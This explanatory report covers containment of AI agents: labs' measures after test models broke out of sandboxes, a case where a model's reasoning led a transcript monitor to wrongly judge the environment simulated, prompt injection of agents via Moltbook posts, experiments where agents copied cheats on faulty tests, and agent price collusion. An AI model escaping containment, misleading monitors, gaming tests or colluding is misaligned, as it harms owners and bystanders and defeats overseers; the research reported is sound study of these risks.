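OpenAI first imposed strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It has since built more isolated sandboxes and network controls meant to stop a single compromised service from opening a path to the internet by itself. Automated monitors now read the reasoning its more capable models write during training and tests that involve tool use. When the most severe alerts arrive, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

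OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so they should do well on that case. Their performance on a different kind of failure is less certain.

Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on the configuration of the environment as its single layer of protection. It added software that blocks an action before it runs if a model appears to be probing the boundary or has unexpected internet access. Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to certain practices. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the partner verifies this before every test. The model should also try to break out beforehand under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and the partner must confirm that the task can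 be solved.

These rules also change the model's instructions from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet." If somebody misconfigures the network, the first statement becomes false and may lead the model to treat real computers as part of the exercise, while the second still applies. The new wording is a sensible precaution, but it is an administrative control, which works only if the model follows it.

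Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but that a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led that monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. One advantage of a simple sensor, such as a light curtain, is that it can't be misled by reasoning.

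AISI is adding finer network controls to its attack exercises, along with monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Internet access must now be justified each time. The institute had allowed it so that tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. A closed sandbox may make an agent look less dangerous than it is. AISI concluded that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". In several cases, people outside the institute had prevented harm by being cautious, though they had never agreed to take part in the test.

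### How regulators responded

In the United States, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the EU's AI Act on developers of advanced models.

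According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments that the models cannot break out of. By then, it was also looking into a later case. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as having seen "many losses of control recently".

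Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Act may not apply to the incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the law covers models that leave a test environment. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Exempting all testing would leave a serious gap, because developers know least about what a model can do when they are testing it before release.

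Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to secure those models and their infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. But companies can't report an incident until they notice it, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January incident.

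## Networks reserved for AI agents

A sandbox can confine one agent, but many agents also need to interact with outside services and other people's agents. In their proposals for governing agents, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a finding by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have grown by over 1,700%. One response is to give agents their own places to communicate, so that their traffic, errors and scams stay away from people.

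The idea of a network reserved for AI agents has three versions. A platform can let only agents take part while people watch. A network layer separate from the web can give agents their own addresses and connections. Identity rules leave agents and people on the same internet but mark the agents, so websites can decide what to let them do.

### A forum for agents, with people watching

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote while people only read. It resembles Reddit and has thousands of topic boards. It is the best available test of whether a site can keep people and agents apart, though it was more of a curiosity than a safety measure.

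Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, free software that turns an AI model into a personal assistant. The owner installs the software, writes files that set the agent's personality and tells the agent to join the site. The agent then runs at set intervals, from every half hour to every few hours, reading recent posts and deciding whether to respond. By 6 May the site had 3.1 million posts and 1.7 million comments from 179,062 agents, according to *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of the agents' language.

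An agent posts by sending its text with an access key, which works like a password. At first, the site did not check whether an AI had written the text. In February it added a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle in garbled text that an AI model can solve faster than a person.

### People posing as agents

The boundary did little to keep people out. The security company Zenity explains in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* (Zenity Labs) that an owner can tell an agent exactly what to post, and it will comply. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) says a person can also easily get past the puzzle by solving it by hand or passing it to an AI model.

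404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed that, for the first few days, a badly configured database let people post as any agent on the site, even if they had no agent of their own. The security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each. In *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026), a Wiz researcher said he could register a million agents in minutes.

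Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that people directed from those that agents made on their own. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, and prompting by a person should make the timing less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Li classified accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The data covered 226,938 posts over 14 days, and 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify.

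Only 15.3% of these accounts looked autonomous, while 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, such as claims of consciousness and an invented religion, to the first accounts that posted about them. None of the six themes clearly began with an autonomous agent.

The database leak provided an accidental check on the method. After the leak, the site shut down for about 44 hours and cancelled every access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, far above the overall share. This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts.

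The timing measure is also sensitive to interruptions. Suppose 19 of an agent's 20 gaps between posts last 4 hours and one lasts 44. The average gap is 6 hours and the standard deviation is almost 9, so the ratio is about 1.5. Unless the analysis removes the outage, this otherwise regular agent will look human-influenced. Gaps may also appear when an agent runs on schedule but finds nothing worth posting. Li's percentages are therefore rough, though the conclusion that people were behind much of the activity agrees with other evidence.

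Some of that evidence comes from *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which studied 27,269 agents and their 137,485 posts over nine days. Activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, although software can run at any hour. About one agent in seven showed signs of coordination with others, such as numbered names or duplicate posts. In the largest such operation, 136 accounts posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times.

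### What the agents read

Several teams measured how much of the content was harmful. For *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the German cybersecurity centre CISPA collected 44,411 posts from before 1 February. They sorted 381 posts by hand into nine topics and five levels of toxicity. They then had an AI model label the full set, after checking that it agreed with the hand labels about 92% of the time.

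The model rated 73% of the posts safe. The rest ranged from mild provocation to scams and other plainly malicious content, which made up 1.4%. The model rated 93% of technical posts safe but only 40% of political ones. In the worst hour, two-thirds of all posts were harmful. One agent produced 4,535 near-identical posts, less than ten seconds apart.

The security company 10a Labs used similar categories on 228,684 posts over 17 days and classed 18.3% as harmful. Jiang and colleagues found a similar share, 18.6%, when mild provocation is excluded from the 27% of posts they did not rate safe. The share of malicious posts is also nearly the same, at 1.5%. The two datasets overlap, and both teams used AI models to label the posts, so this is not fully independent confirmation, but it suggests that the problem outlasted the chaotic first week.

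A malicious post on Moltbook can work as a prompt injection, whereas one on an ordinary forum has to persuade a person. An AI model receives its owner's request and a stranger's post as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey. The attacker may try to make the agent reveal a password, install unsafe software or repeat the message, which would expose other agents to the same attack.

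Zhang and colleagues report that 31.9% of flagged attacks used persuasion and 3.7% used prompt injection. The difference depends heavily on definitions, because a persuasive post that gets an agent to act against its owner's wishes is also a prompt injection in the broad sense. They also found that attack posts scored six times as high as normal ones and concluded that the site's ranking system amplified attacks.

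That average is misleading because the top four posts together had almost 2.8 million points. That would be more than half the total for attack posts even if all 15,915 flagged attacks were posts rather than comments. The top post alone had 730,718 points, about 27 times the number of agents in the study. Mass-registered accounts or faulty vote counting probably inflated its score.

### Agents with their owners' keys

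The more serious failure was in the other direction. Moltbook's boundary surrounded a website, but the agents ran on their owners' computers, where OpenClaw can read and manage files and connect to messaging apps, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Every agent on the forum was therefore also a route out of it and into its owner's computer.

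Nolan quotes the programmer Simon Willison's warning that an agent is dangerous if it has a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Moltbook supplied the untrusted content, and many owners had already given their agents the other two. Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that someone who hijacks an agent may gain all its permissions, including access to its owner's email, calendar and files.

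Agents regularly downloaded instructions from Moltbook and followed them. Willison noted that this made them all dependent on the site's owner staying honest and its server staying secure. Wiz had found the server's database open to anyone, with about 1.5 million access keys and tens of thousands of email addresses inside.

Zenity tested how easily outsiders could reach the agents. Its researchers wrote Moltbook posts that encouraged agents to visit a web page that only recorded visits. In less than a week, the page received over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. Moltbook limited how often each account could post and suspended accounts that posted repetitive text, but the researchers got around both rules by using several accounts and varying the text.

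The experiment shows that strangers could make software on other people's computers do something the owners had not asked for. The researchers believe harmful instructions could have travelled the same way, but they did not test how many agents would have obeyed them. An internet address does not always correspond to one agent, since one computer can run several and a person could have clicked the link. Zenity also sells protection against such attacks.

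Owners could have reduced the danger by running the agent in a sandbox with no private files or accounts, but this would have removed most of the reasons for having a personal assistant. Moltbook had no way to put the agents into a safe state, because shutting down the forum stopped the conversation and left every agent running with its permissions intact.

### What became of Moltbook

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its two founders. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes an internal post in which Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, described a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". Meta was apparently more interested in knowing who owned each agent than in keeping people out.

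Owners then had to verify themselves to renew their access keys, and new terms made them responsible for what their agents did. The site is still running. In June it listed 206,839 agents with verified owners, about 7% of the 2.9 million registered.

Two later studies suggest that the novelty has faded. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) examined 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents over nearly five months. Individual agents' output became less varied, and the agents became slightly more similar to one another. Some stayed original, which the study links partly to how their owners used them. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit and found that interactions on Moltbook were mostly one-way. Zhang and colleagues had already found that only 4.1% of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

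### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents that work as a team read each other's output much more closely than Moltbook's agents seem to, so a bad example may spread further. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. An automated check labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, even if it used a forbidden trick.

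When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow.

Rejecting cheats did not stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied the approach. Vaid suggests this is because agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, and because the record also shows them a method that passes the test. A rejection label removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better, but Vaid did not test this.

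Another set of experiments used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 others were always honest, and nothing was labelled. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. At 30%, an agent with six randomly chosen neighbours has an 88% chance of seeing at least one cheat (1 − 0.7⁶).

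These results depend strongly on the model and the task. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. All the network agents and most of the other experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a flawed test, so the experiments don't show that fraud or prompt injections would spread at the same rates.

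Early warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. When a team's unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. A network reserved for agents therefore needs someone who can object before bad work becomes the accepted example. It also needs checks on outgoing work, because keeping people away from the agents doesn't improve what they send out.

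### A separate network layer

A more ambitious proposal would separate agents in the network beneath websites. In *Problem Statement*, Teodor (2026) argues that the internet's addresses suit fixed machines and organisations, while an agent may move between computers or run on a laptop that outsiders cannot contact directly. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It was due to expire in September 2026.

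Teodor proposes a virtual network that runs over the existing internet. A registry would give each agent a permanent address that it kept when it moved. Two agents could exchange messages only after both had agreed, and either could withdraw consent later. All traffic would be encrypted, and agents would be invisible to strangers by default.

Mutual consent would have stopped much of what went wrong on Moltbook, where any account could put text in front of thousands of agents. But Teodor acknowledges that a prompt injection could make an agent accept a contact it should refuse. An attacker who broke into the registry could also redirect messages or impersonate agents. Encryption and invisibility would protect owners' privacy but make it harder for outsiders to notice a scam or a spreading error.

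The draft is meant to connect agents, and it contains no rule keeping them off the ordinary internet. An agent with an address on the new network could still read its owner's email and use websites, just as Moltbook's agents could.

Park and Siddique, in their August 2026 Internet-Draft *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, instead prefer to extend the protocols that already carry web traffic and to add new ones only where those fall short. The draft "does not define a separate Internet", and it proposes neither a new network layer nor one protocol for all agents. They also advise against a single global registry of agents.

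Park and Siddique think information about authority is missing. A website can already verify that a visitor holds a valid key, but it may lack information about which agent is using the key, who sent the agent or how much the agent is allowed to spend. They want protocols to treat these as separate questions. An agent might prove its identity but lack permission to make a purchase, or have permission but be running software that someone has tampered with.

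Park and Siddique's approach suits most uses of agents better, because the shops, banks and booking systems that agents need are on the shared internet. Moving agents to a separate network would require either rebuilding those services there or adding so many connections to the internet that the agents would hardly be separated from it. A closed network makes more sense inside one company, where the same managers control every agent and can refuse to give them accounts on outside services. However, Park and Siddique's draft is only a list of requirements and, like Teodor's, has no official standing.

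### Telling a person from an agent

Every version of the idea needs a way to tell who or what is at the other end of a connection. Hadfield and colleagues propose an identifier for agents that works like a licence plate. The owner registers the agent with a third-party registry, which issues an identifier that does not reveal the owner's name. If the agent causes harm, an investigator can ask the registry who is responsible. A website could ignore the identifier for a harmless request, check that it exists for a riskier one, and demand details of the agent's authority before a large payment.

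Proof of personhood verifies people instead of agents. An issuer checks once, perhaps with a passport or a face scan, that someone is a real person who has not already enrolled, and gives them a credential. The holder can then show a website that a person is behind an account without revealing who that person is.

| Approach | What a participant must show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-only platform | An access key and a solved puzzle | Whether a person chose the words |
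| Agent network layer | A registered address and the other side's consent | Who or what is controlling the software |
| Agent ID | An identifier linked to a responsible owner | Whether a visitor without one is a person |
| Proof of personhood | A credential issued to one real person | Whether that person has handed it to an agent |

None of these methods can prove whether a person or an agent is acting at a given moment. A person can use an agent to pass a test meant for agents, and an agent with its owner's login can pass as a person. A registry can establish who is responsible for an account, which is often more useful. If Moltbook had allowed only one agent per verified person, its 17,000 owners could have registered at most 17,000 agents instead of 1.5 million.

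Agent IDs work only if websites refuse unmarked agents, since a scammer has no reason to register. To do that, a website has to tell unmarked agents from people, so people may have to prove that they are not agents, a burden Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of people, a site with 10 million human visitors a day turns away 100,000 of them. It therefore makes sense to reserve strict checks for actions such as opening a bank account, and to let people and agents read public pages without any checks.

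Copying also complicates identification, because an owner can duplicate an agent thousands of times in minutes. A website that bans one copy for misconduct bans them all if they share an identifier. If each copy has its own, a banned agent can return under a new identifier unless the registry records which copies came from which original. Hadfield and colleagues want ID systems to keep these records, even for agents that exist for only 20 milliseconds.

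## Separate economies for AI agents

A registry can establish who is responsible when an agent causes a loss, but it does not limit the size of the loss. Some researchers therefore want agents to trade with one another in separate markets, with people controlling how value moves between those markets and the ordinary economy.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the main version of this proposal. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with each other. In one example, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One assistant gives way, and the other pays it in a currency made for agents, which the first can then spend on a request its owner cares about more.

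### Origin and permeability

Tomašev and colleagues classify these economies by their origin and by how permeable their boundary is. The origin is deliberate if somebody designs the economy for a purpose, and spontaneous if it grows out of people's everyday use of agents. The more permeable the boundary, the more the economies inside and outside it can affect each other.

Economies built deliberately for AI agents vary in how permeable they are to the human economy. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an almost impermeable one, a Microsoft test market with invented customers, invented businesses and no real money. The staff market in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was permeable because agents traded employees' real belongings.

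Spontaneous but closed economies are harder to find. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes what may be the nearest example. Agents in a test environment had limited resources and needed energy to keep running, and they began to produce things, exchange resources and negotiate without being told to. Researchers had built the environment, so the economy was only partly spontaneous.

The remaining combination is a spontaneous and permeable economy, in which assistants shop and bargain on the open internet using ordinary money. In the extreme case, agents simply take part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people deliberately change course.

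They also acknowledge that agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money, so "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". No single actor controls how permeable the sandbox is. If ten exchanges convert agent currency into dollars and nine limit the amount, anyone who wants to move a large sum will use the tenth. The nine then lose business, and the economy outside is hardly any safer.

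Size matters too. If half of a country's trade went through agent markets, a collapse there would hurt everyone, whatever currency the agents used.

### Currencies and controlled exchange

An agent-only currency puts a delay between fast trading and people's bank accounts. Agents could make thousands of deals a minute in credits, and a mistake would change only credit balances until somebody converted the credits to ordinary money. That exchange is the main link between the two economies. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that owners might trade credits for computing time or for a budget to act in the real world, with some human oversight of the exchange.

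Giving each community or purpose its own currency could keep a collapse in one market from spreading to the others. Some designers of community currencies would forbid exchange between currencies, while a looser rule would allow it up to a low limit.

The currency could also make bargaining between agents fairer. If every user received the same number of credits, a rich user's assistant could not simply outbid a poor user's. This would require controls on buying credits as well as on converting them back into money, because a rich user who could buy unlimited credits would regain the advantage. It would also require proof of personhood, because otherwise one person could claim thousands of allowances, just as owners on Moltbook registered thousands of agents. A more capable agent may still get more for the same credits.

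Because people cannot follow trading at this speed, Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Monitoring software would enforce basic rules and flag anomalies, a second automated system could freeze an account or transaction while it collected evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest and most serious cases.

### Gateways and the leakage problem

Three months later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) developed the boundary into a safety measure in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They worried that very general abilities might first appear in a network of specialised agents that hire and help each other, even if no single agent had those abilities. Testing each agent separately would then miss the danger.

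The proposal would first insulate the agent market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, which are services that pass on only approved information, and would not browse the web. A person would check each payment, piece of running code or message before it could affect anything outside the market.

An agent market is economically valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let out harm. The paper calls this the leakage problem. Closing a channel makes the market safer but less useful.

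People can also check only a limited number of transactions. If agents make 10,000 outgoing transactions an hour and each check takes two minutes, the market needs about 333 people checking at any moment. If software selects the most suspicious 1% for review, four people are enough, but safety then depends on the software choosing the right 100 transactions each hour. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a highly capable system might overwhelm the human checkers or manipulate them.

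They therefore add other defences, including automatic circuit breakers that respond in stages. A sudden rise in trading might first lead to higher fees or a limit on how often certain agents can act, and in the worst case to a pause of all non-essential activity. Full trading resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it, much like the manual reset outside a robot cell.

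A small tax on each interaction could discourage agents from flooding the market with offers. Agents might also have to deposit a bond before taking on risky work and forfeit it if they caused harm. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose less safe agents unless certified ones receive some reward.

### Permissions that depend on test results

A gateway can treat agents differently based on how they perform under pressure. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes testing whether an agent still follows its instructions when the text is shortened, whether it rejects invented facts, and how it responds to pressure in ethical dilemmas.

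An agent's lowest score determines its economic tier, so excellent fact-checking cannot make up for poor obedience. Each tier has a budget ceiling. The lowest tier covers small, pre-approved tasks, and higher tiers let an agent find its own contracts, create other agents and eventually modify itself.

Suppose the thresholds for the first four tiers are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85 on every test. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would qualify for tiers 4, 3 and 2, and its lowest score puts it in tier 2. Baxi also reduces scores as they age, multiplying each by *e*^(−*λt*), where *t* is the time since the test and *λ* is the rate of decay. At a rate of 0.05 a month, the lowest score falls from 0.5 to 0.37 in six months, and the agent drops to tier 1 unless it passes a new test. Random checks can demote it sooner, and any change to the model cancels its certificate.

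An agent that delegates a task remains liable for it and may delegate only to agents that qualify for the task themselves. This prevents a well-certified agent from lending its permissions to an uncertified one.

The budget ceiling is the most useful part of the design, but it limits only the total penalties in an agent's contracts. The damage to someone outside those contracts could be much larger. The ceiling also applies per agent, so 1,000 agents with ceilings of $10,000 each could together owe $10 million.

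Baxi also claims to prove that the economy's overall safety, an average weighted by each agent's exposure, never falls as the economy grows. The proof does not work. If one agent scores 0.9 and an equally exposed newcomer scores 0.6, the average drops to 0.75.

Nobody has tested the design in a working market, as Baxi acknowledges. It also covers only tasks whose results a machine can check, which excludes work such as strategic advice. An ungoverned economy would continue alongside the governed one, and an agent refused a permission in the governed economy could look for work outside it.

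### How losses get past a limit on conversion

If an exchange limits the conversion of agent credits into ordinary money to 1 million dollars in any 24 hours, and a crisis takes two days to detect, the direct outflow before detection is at most 2 million dollars. A limit that reset at midnight would allow up to 3 million, because the two days could fall across three dates.

The limit applies to conversion, but people outside can lose money without converting anything. Suppose outside lenders have lent 20 million dollars against credits worth 25 million. If the credits lose 80% of their value and the borrowers cannot repay, the lenders are left with credits worth 5 million and lose 15 million. The conversion limit makes this worse because they need at least five days to turn the remaining credits into dollars.

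Contracts can also spread losses from the agent economy to outside businesses. If agents schedule deliveries for 300 shops and the market freezes, each shop might lose $10,000 of fresh stock. Losses can spread through imitation too, even without a formal connection. If 500 outside companies have copied a trading strategy that worked inside the agent economy, and each loses $20,000 when the strategy fails, together they lose another $10 million.

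| Route | Loss outside, in this example |
|---|---|
| Direct conversion | up to $2 million |
| Loans against credits | $15 million |
| Failed deliveries | $3 million |
| Copied strategy | $10 million |
| Total | up to $30 million |

The total is 15 times the permitted outflow. The amounts are invented, but the routes are realistic. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how easily a strategy might be copied. Researchers repeatedly rewrote pricing agents' instructions to increase the agents' profits, and the agents learned to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The final instructions worked in test markets with different demand too. A few paragraphs of text could therefore carry this behaviour out of a closed economy without any money crossing the boundary.

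Detection time can matter more than the daily limit. If a fraud drained the full $1 million a day unnoticed for a year, the direct losses alone would be $365 million. For the conversion limit to work, designers also have to restrict lending against credits and watch for losses too small to cause a crisis.

### The flash crash and trading halts

Automated trading in financial markets has already gone wrong faster than people could react. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Tomašev and colleagues blame automated trading for this "flash crash" and warn that a similar crash in a permeable agent economy could spread to the real economy.

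The official US account begins with an investment firm's program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts follow the value of a group of shares. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster.

The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, which helped the price of the futures begin to recover. But the fall had already spread to other markets, which the pause didn't cover. Many individual shares kept falling there, and a few sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

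US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020. On 16 March it gave people time to think but did not stop the fall, and the index closed 12% down. It also did not cancel the debts of traders who had borrowed to buy shares.

A badly designed trading halt can speed up a fall. China introduced automatic halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after traders appeared to rush to sell before a halt began. AI agents could react much faster than human traders as prices approached the threshold for a halt. Agents should therefore not be able to predict exactly when a halt will come. Halts in an agent economy should also cover linked markets.

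### Regulatory sandboxes and robot zones

The word "sandbox" has a different meaning in law. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) defines a regulatory sandbox as a supervised space where companies can test an innovation in real-world conditions before selling it. Real customers may use the product, so the boundary consists mainly of legal conditions.

Britain's financial regulator opened an influential regulatory sandbox in 2016. A company typically gets restricted permission to test a product on a set number of customers for a set time. If 500 customers may each deposit up to £1,000, their deposits total at most £500,000. This cap resembles a limit on converting AI agents' credits into ordinary money, except that the regulator also knows who bears the losses.

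The European Parliament's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank study of financial technology that found benefits for regulators, companies and consumers, but the World Bank also warned that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh them. That warning applies strongly to agent markets, because a regulator would need staff and software able to follow the trading.

Every EU country must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the deadline by a year (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The amending law also allows the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).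 In September 2026 the European Commission proposed non-binding common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general.

These sandboxes protect a company from part of its legal liability. Under *Article 57*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a company that keeps to its agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined under the Act for breaking its rules. It remains liable for any damage the experiment does to other people. This division is sensible because it encourages companies to test under supervision without leaving bystanders to bear the losses.

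Japan has used special zones to separate robot tests from the rest of the country. From 2003 it let researchers try robots on public streets in a zone in Fukuoka, where they could get exceptions to ordinary traffic rules. Tsukuba later ran a similar zone for riding small stand-up vehicles on the pavement. Limiting the exceptions to a zone keeps test accidents from injuring people elsewhere, but people still walk inside it, so the tests also need supervision and low speeds.

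| Arrangement | What it isolates | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt | Transactions in one market | Debts, and trading in linked markets |
| Financial sandbox | A product, by limiting customers and time | Losses to the customers admitted |
| AI regulatory sandbox | The company's liability for fines | Damage to other people |
| Robot zone | An exception to the rules, within one territory | Whatever companies learn and use elsewhere |

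Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing agent economies in regulatory sandboxes, starting with tasks such as managing a university campus's energy or a city's delivery vehicles. Unlike an agent market on the open internet, a campus has a clear territory and one operator, so it would combine several of these boundaries.

### Experiments with closed markets

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, up to 100 customer agents looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 business agents. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and live music. The experimenters valued a complete match at twice the average price of the items and an incomplete one at nothing. If the dish costs $10 on average, a customer who buys it for $9 gains $11 at a restaurant with live music and loses $9 at one without it.

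When the software showed each customer agent the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible outcome. Outcomes were worse with an ordinary search, and worse still when the search returned more results. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the type of business. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although in their mildest case the agents chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a difference of only 4.5 times. Either way, a business would gain more by making its agent faster than by improving its meals.

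Some businesses advertised invented awards or hid instructions in their descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tricks, but prompt injections often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest business. Newer agents may do better, since these were 2025 models that could not learn from earlier purchases. The experiment remains valuable because nobody lost money when the agents chose badly.

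In Project Deal, AI agents traded real goods from the human economy. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and let agents negotiate for them without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard he already had. The budgets totaled $6,900 and all the participants were volunteers from one office, so even a complete failure would have done little damage.

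Anthropic ran four versions of the market but honoured the deals from only one. In two of the others, it randomly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model, Opus 4.5, got $2.68 more when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. People with the weaker model had not noticed their disadvantage, and the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker one on a scale where 4 was fair. In a larger market, losses like these could go unnoticed for years.

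Much of the evidence on collusion also comes from closed markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient agents kept prices 36% above the competitive benchmark, four kept them 11% above and five only 3%. More competitors may therefore protect customers better than an unenforceable rule against collusion.

Replacing the agents is a less reliable remedy. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot in which the competitive price was $1.47 and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. Collusion formed in three of five two-company markets. It mostly ended when new agents replaced both companies' old ones, but the new agents initially charged more than the monopoly price, so a market operator who pauses trading and swaps the agents may make customers worse off.

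High prices may result from AI agents being bad at setting prices rather than from collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that AI traders in an auction reached the competitive price less reliably than human traders do. In *Sticky Collusion*, the results for new agents, which had no history with their rivals, also suggest that some agents price badly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that few studies have observed agents trading with each other in a live market, so it remains uncertain how far these results apply outside simulations.

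### Whether owners would keep the boundary closed

The strongest practical objection to a separate economy for AI agents is that owners will connect it to the human economy, because that is where the profit is. Project Deal was useful to participants because it exchanged real goods, and 46% of them said they would pay for such a service. Few people would pay for an agent that could earn only credits.

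Some proposals would leave the boundary between agent and human economies open from the start. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets and identities independent of any human, trading in a global market that anyone can join without permission. Such an agent would have no owner whose account a regulator could freeze.

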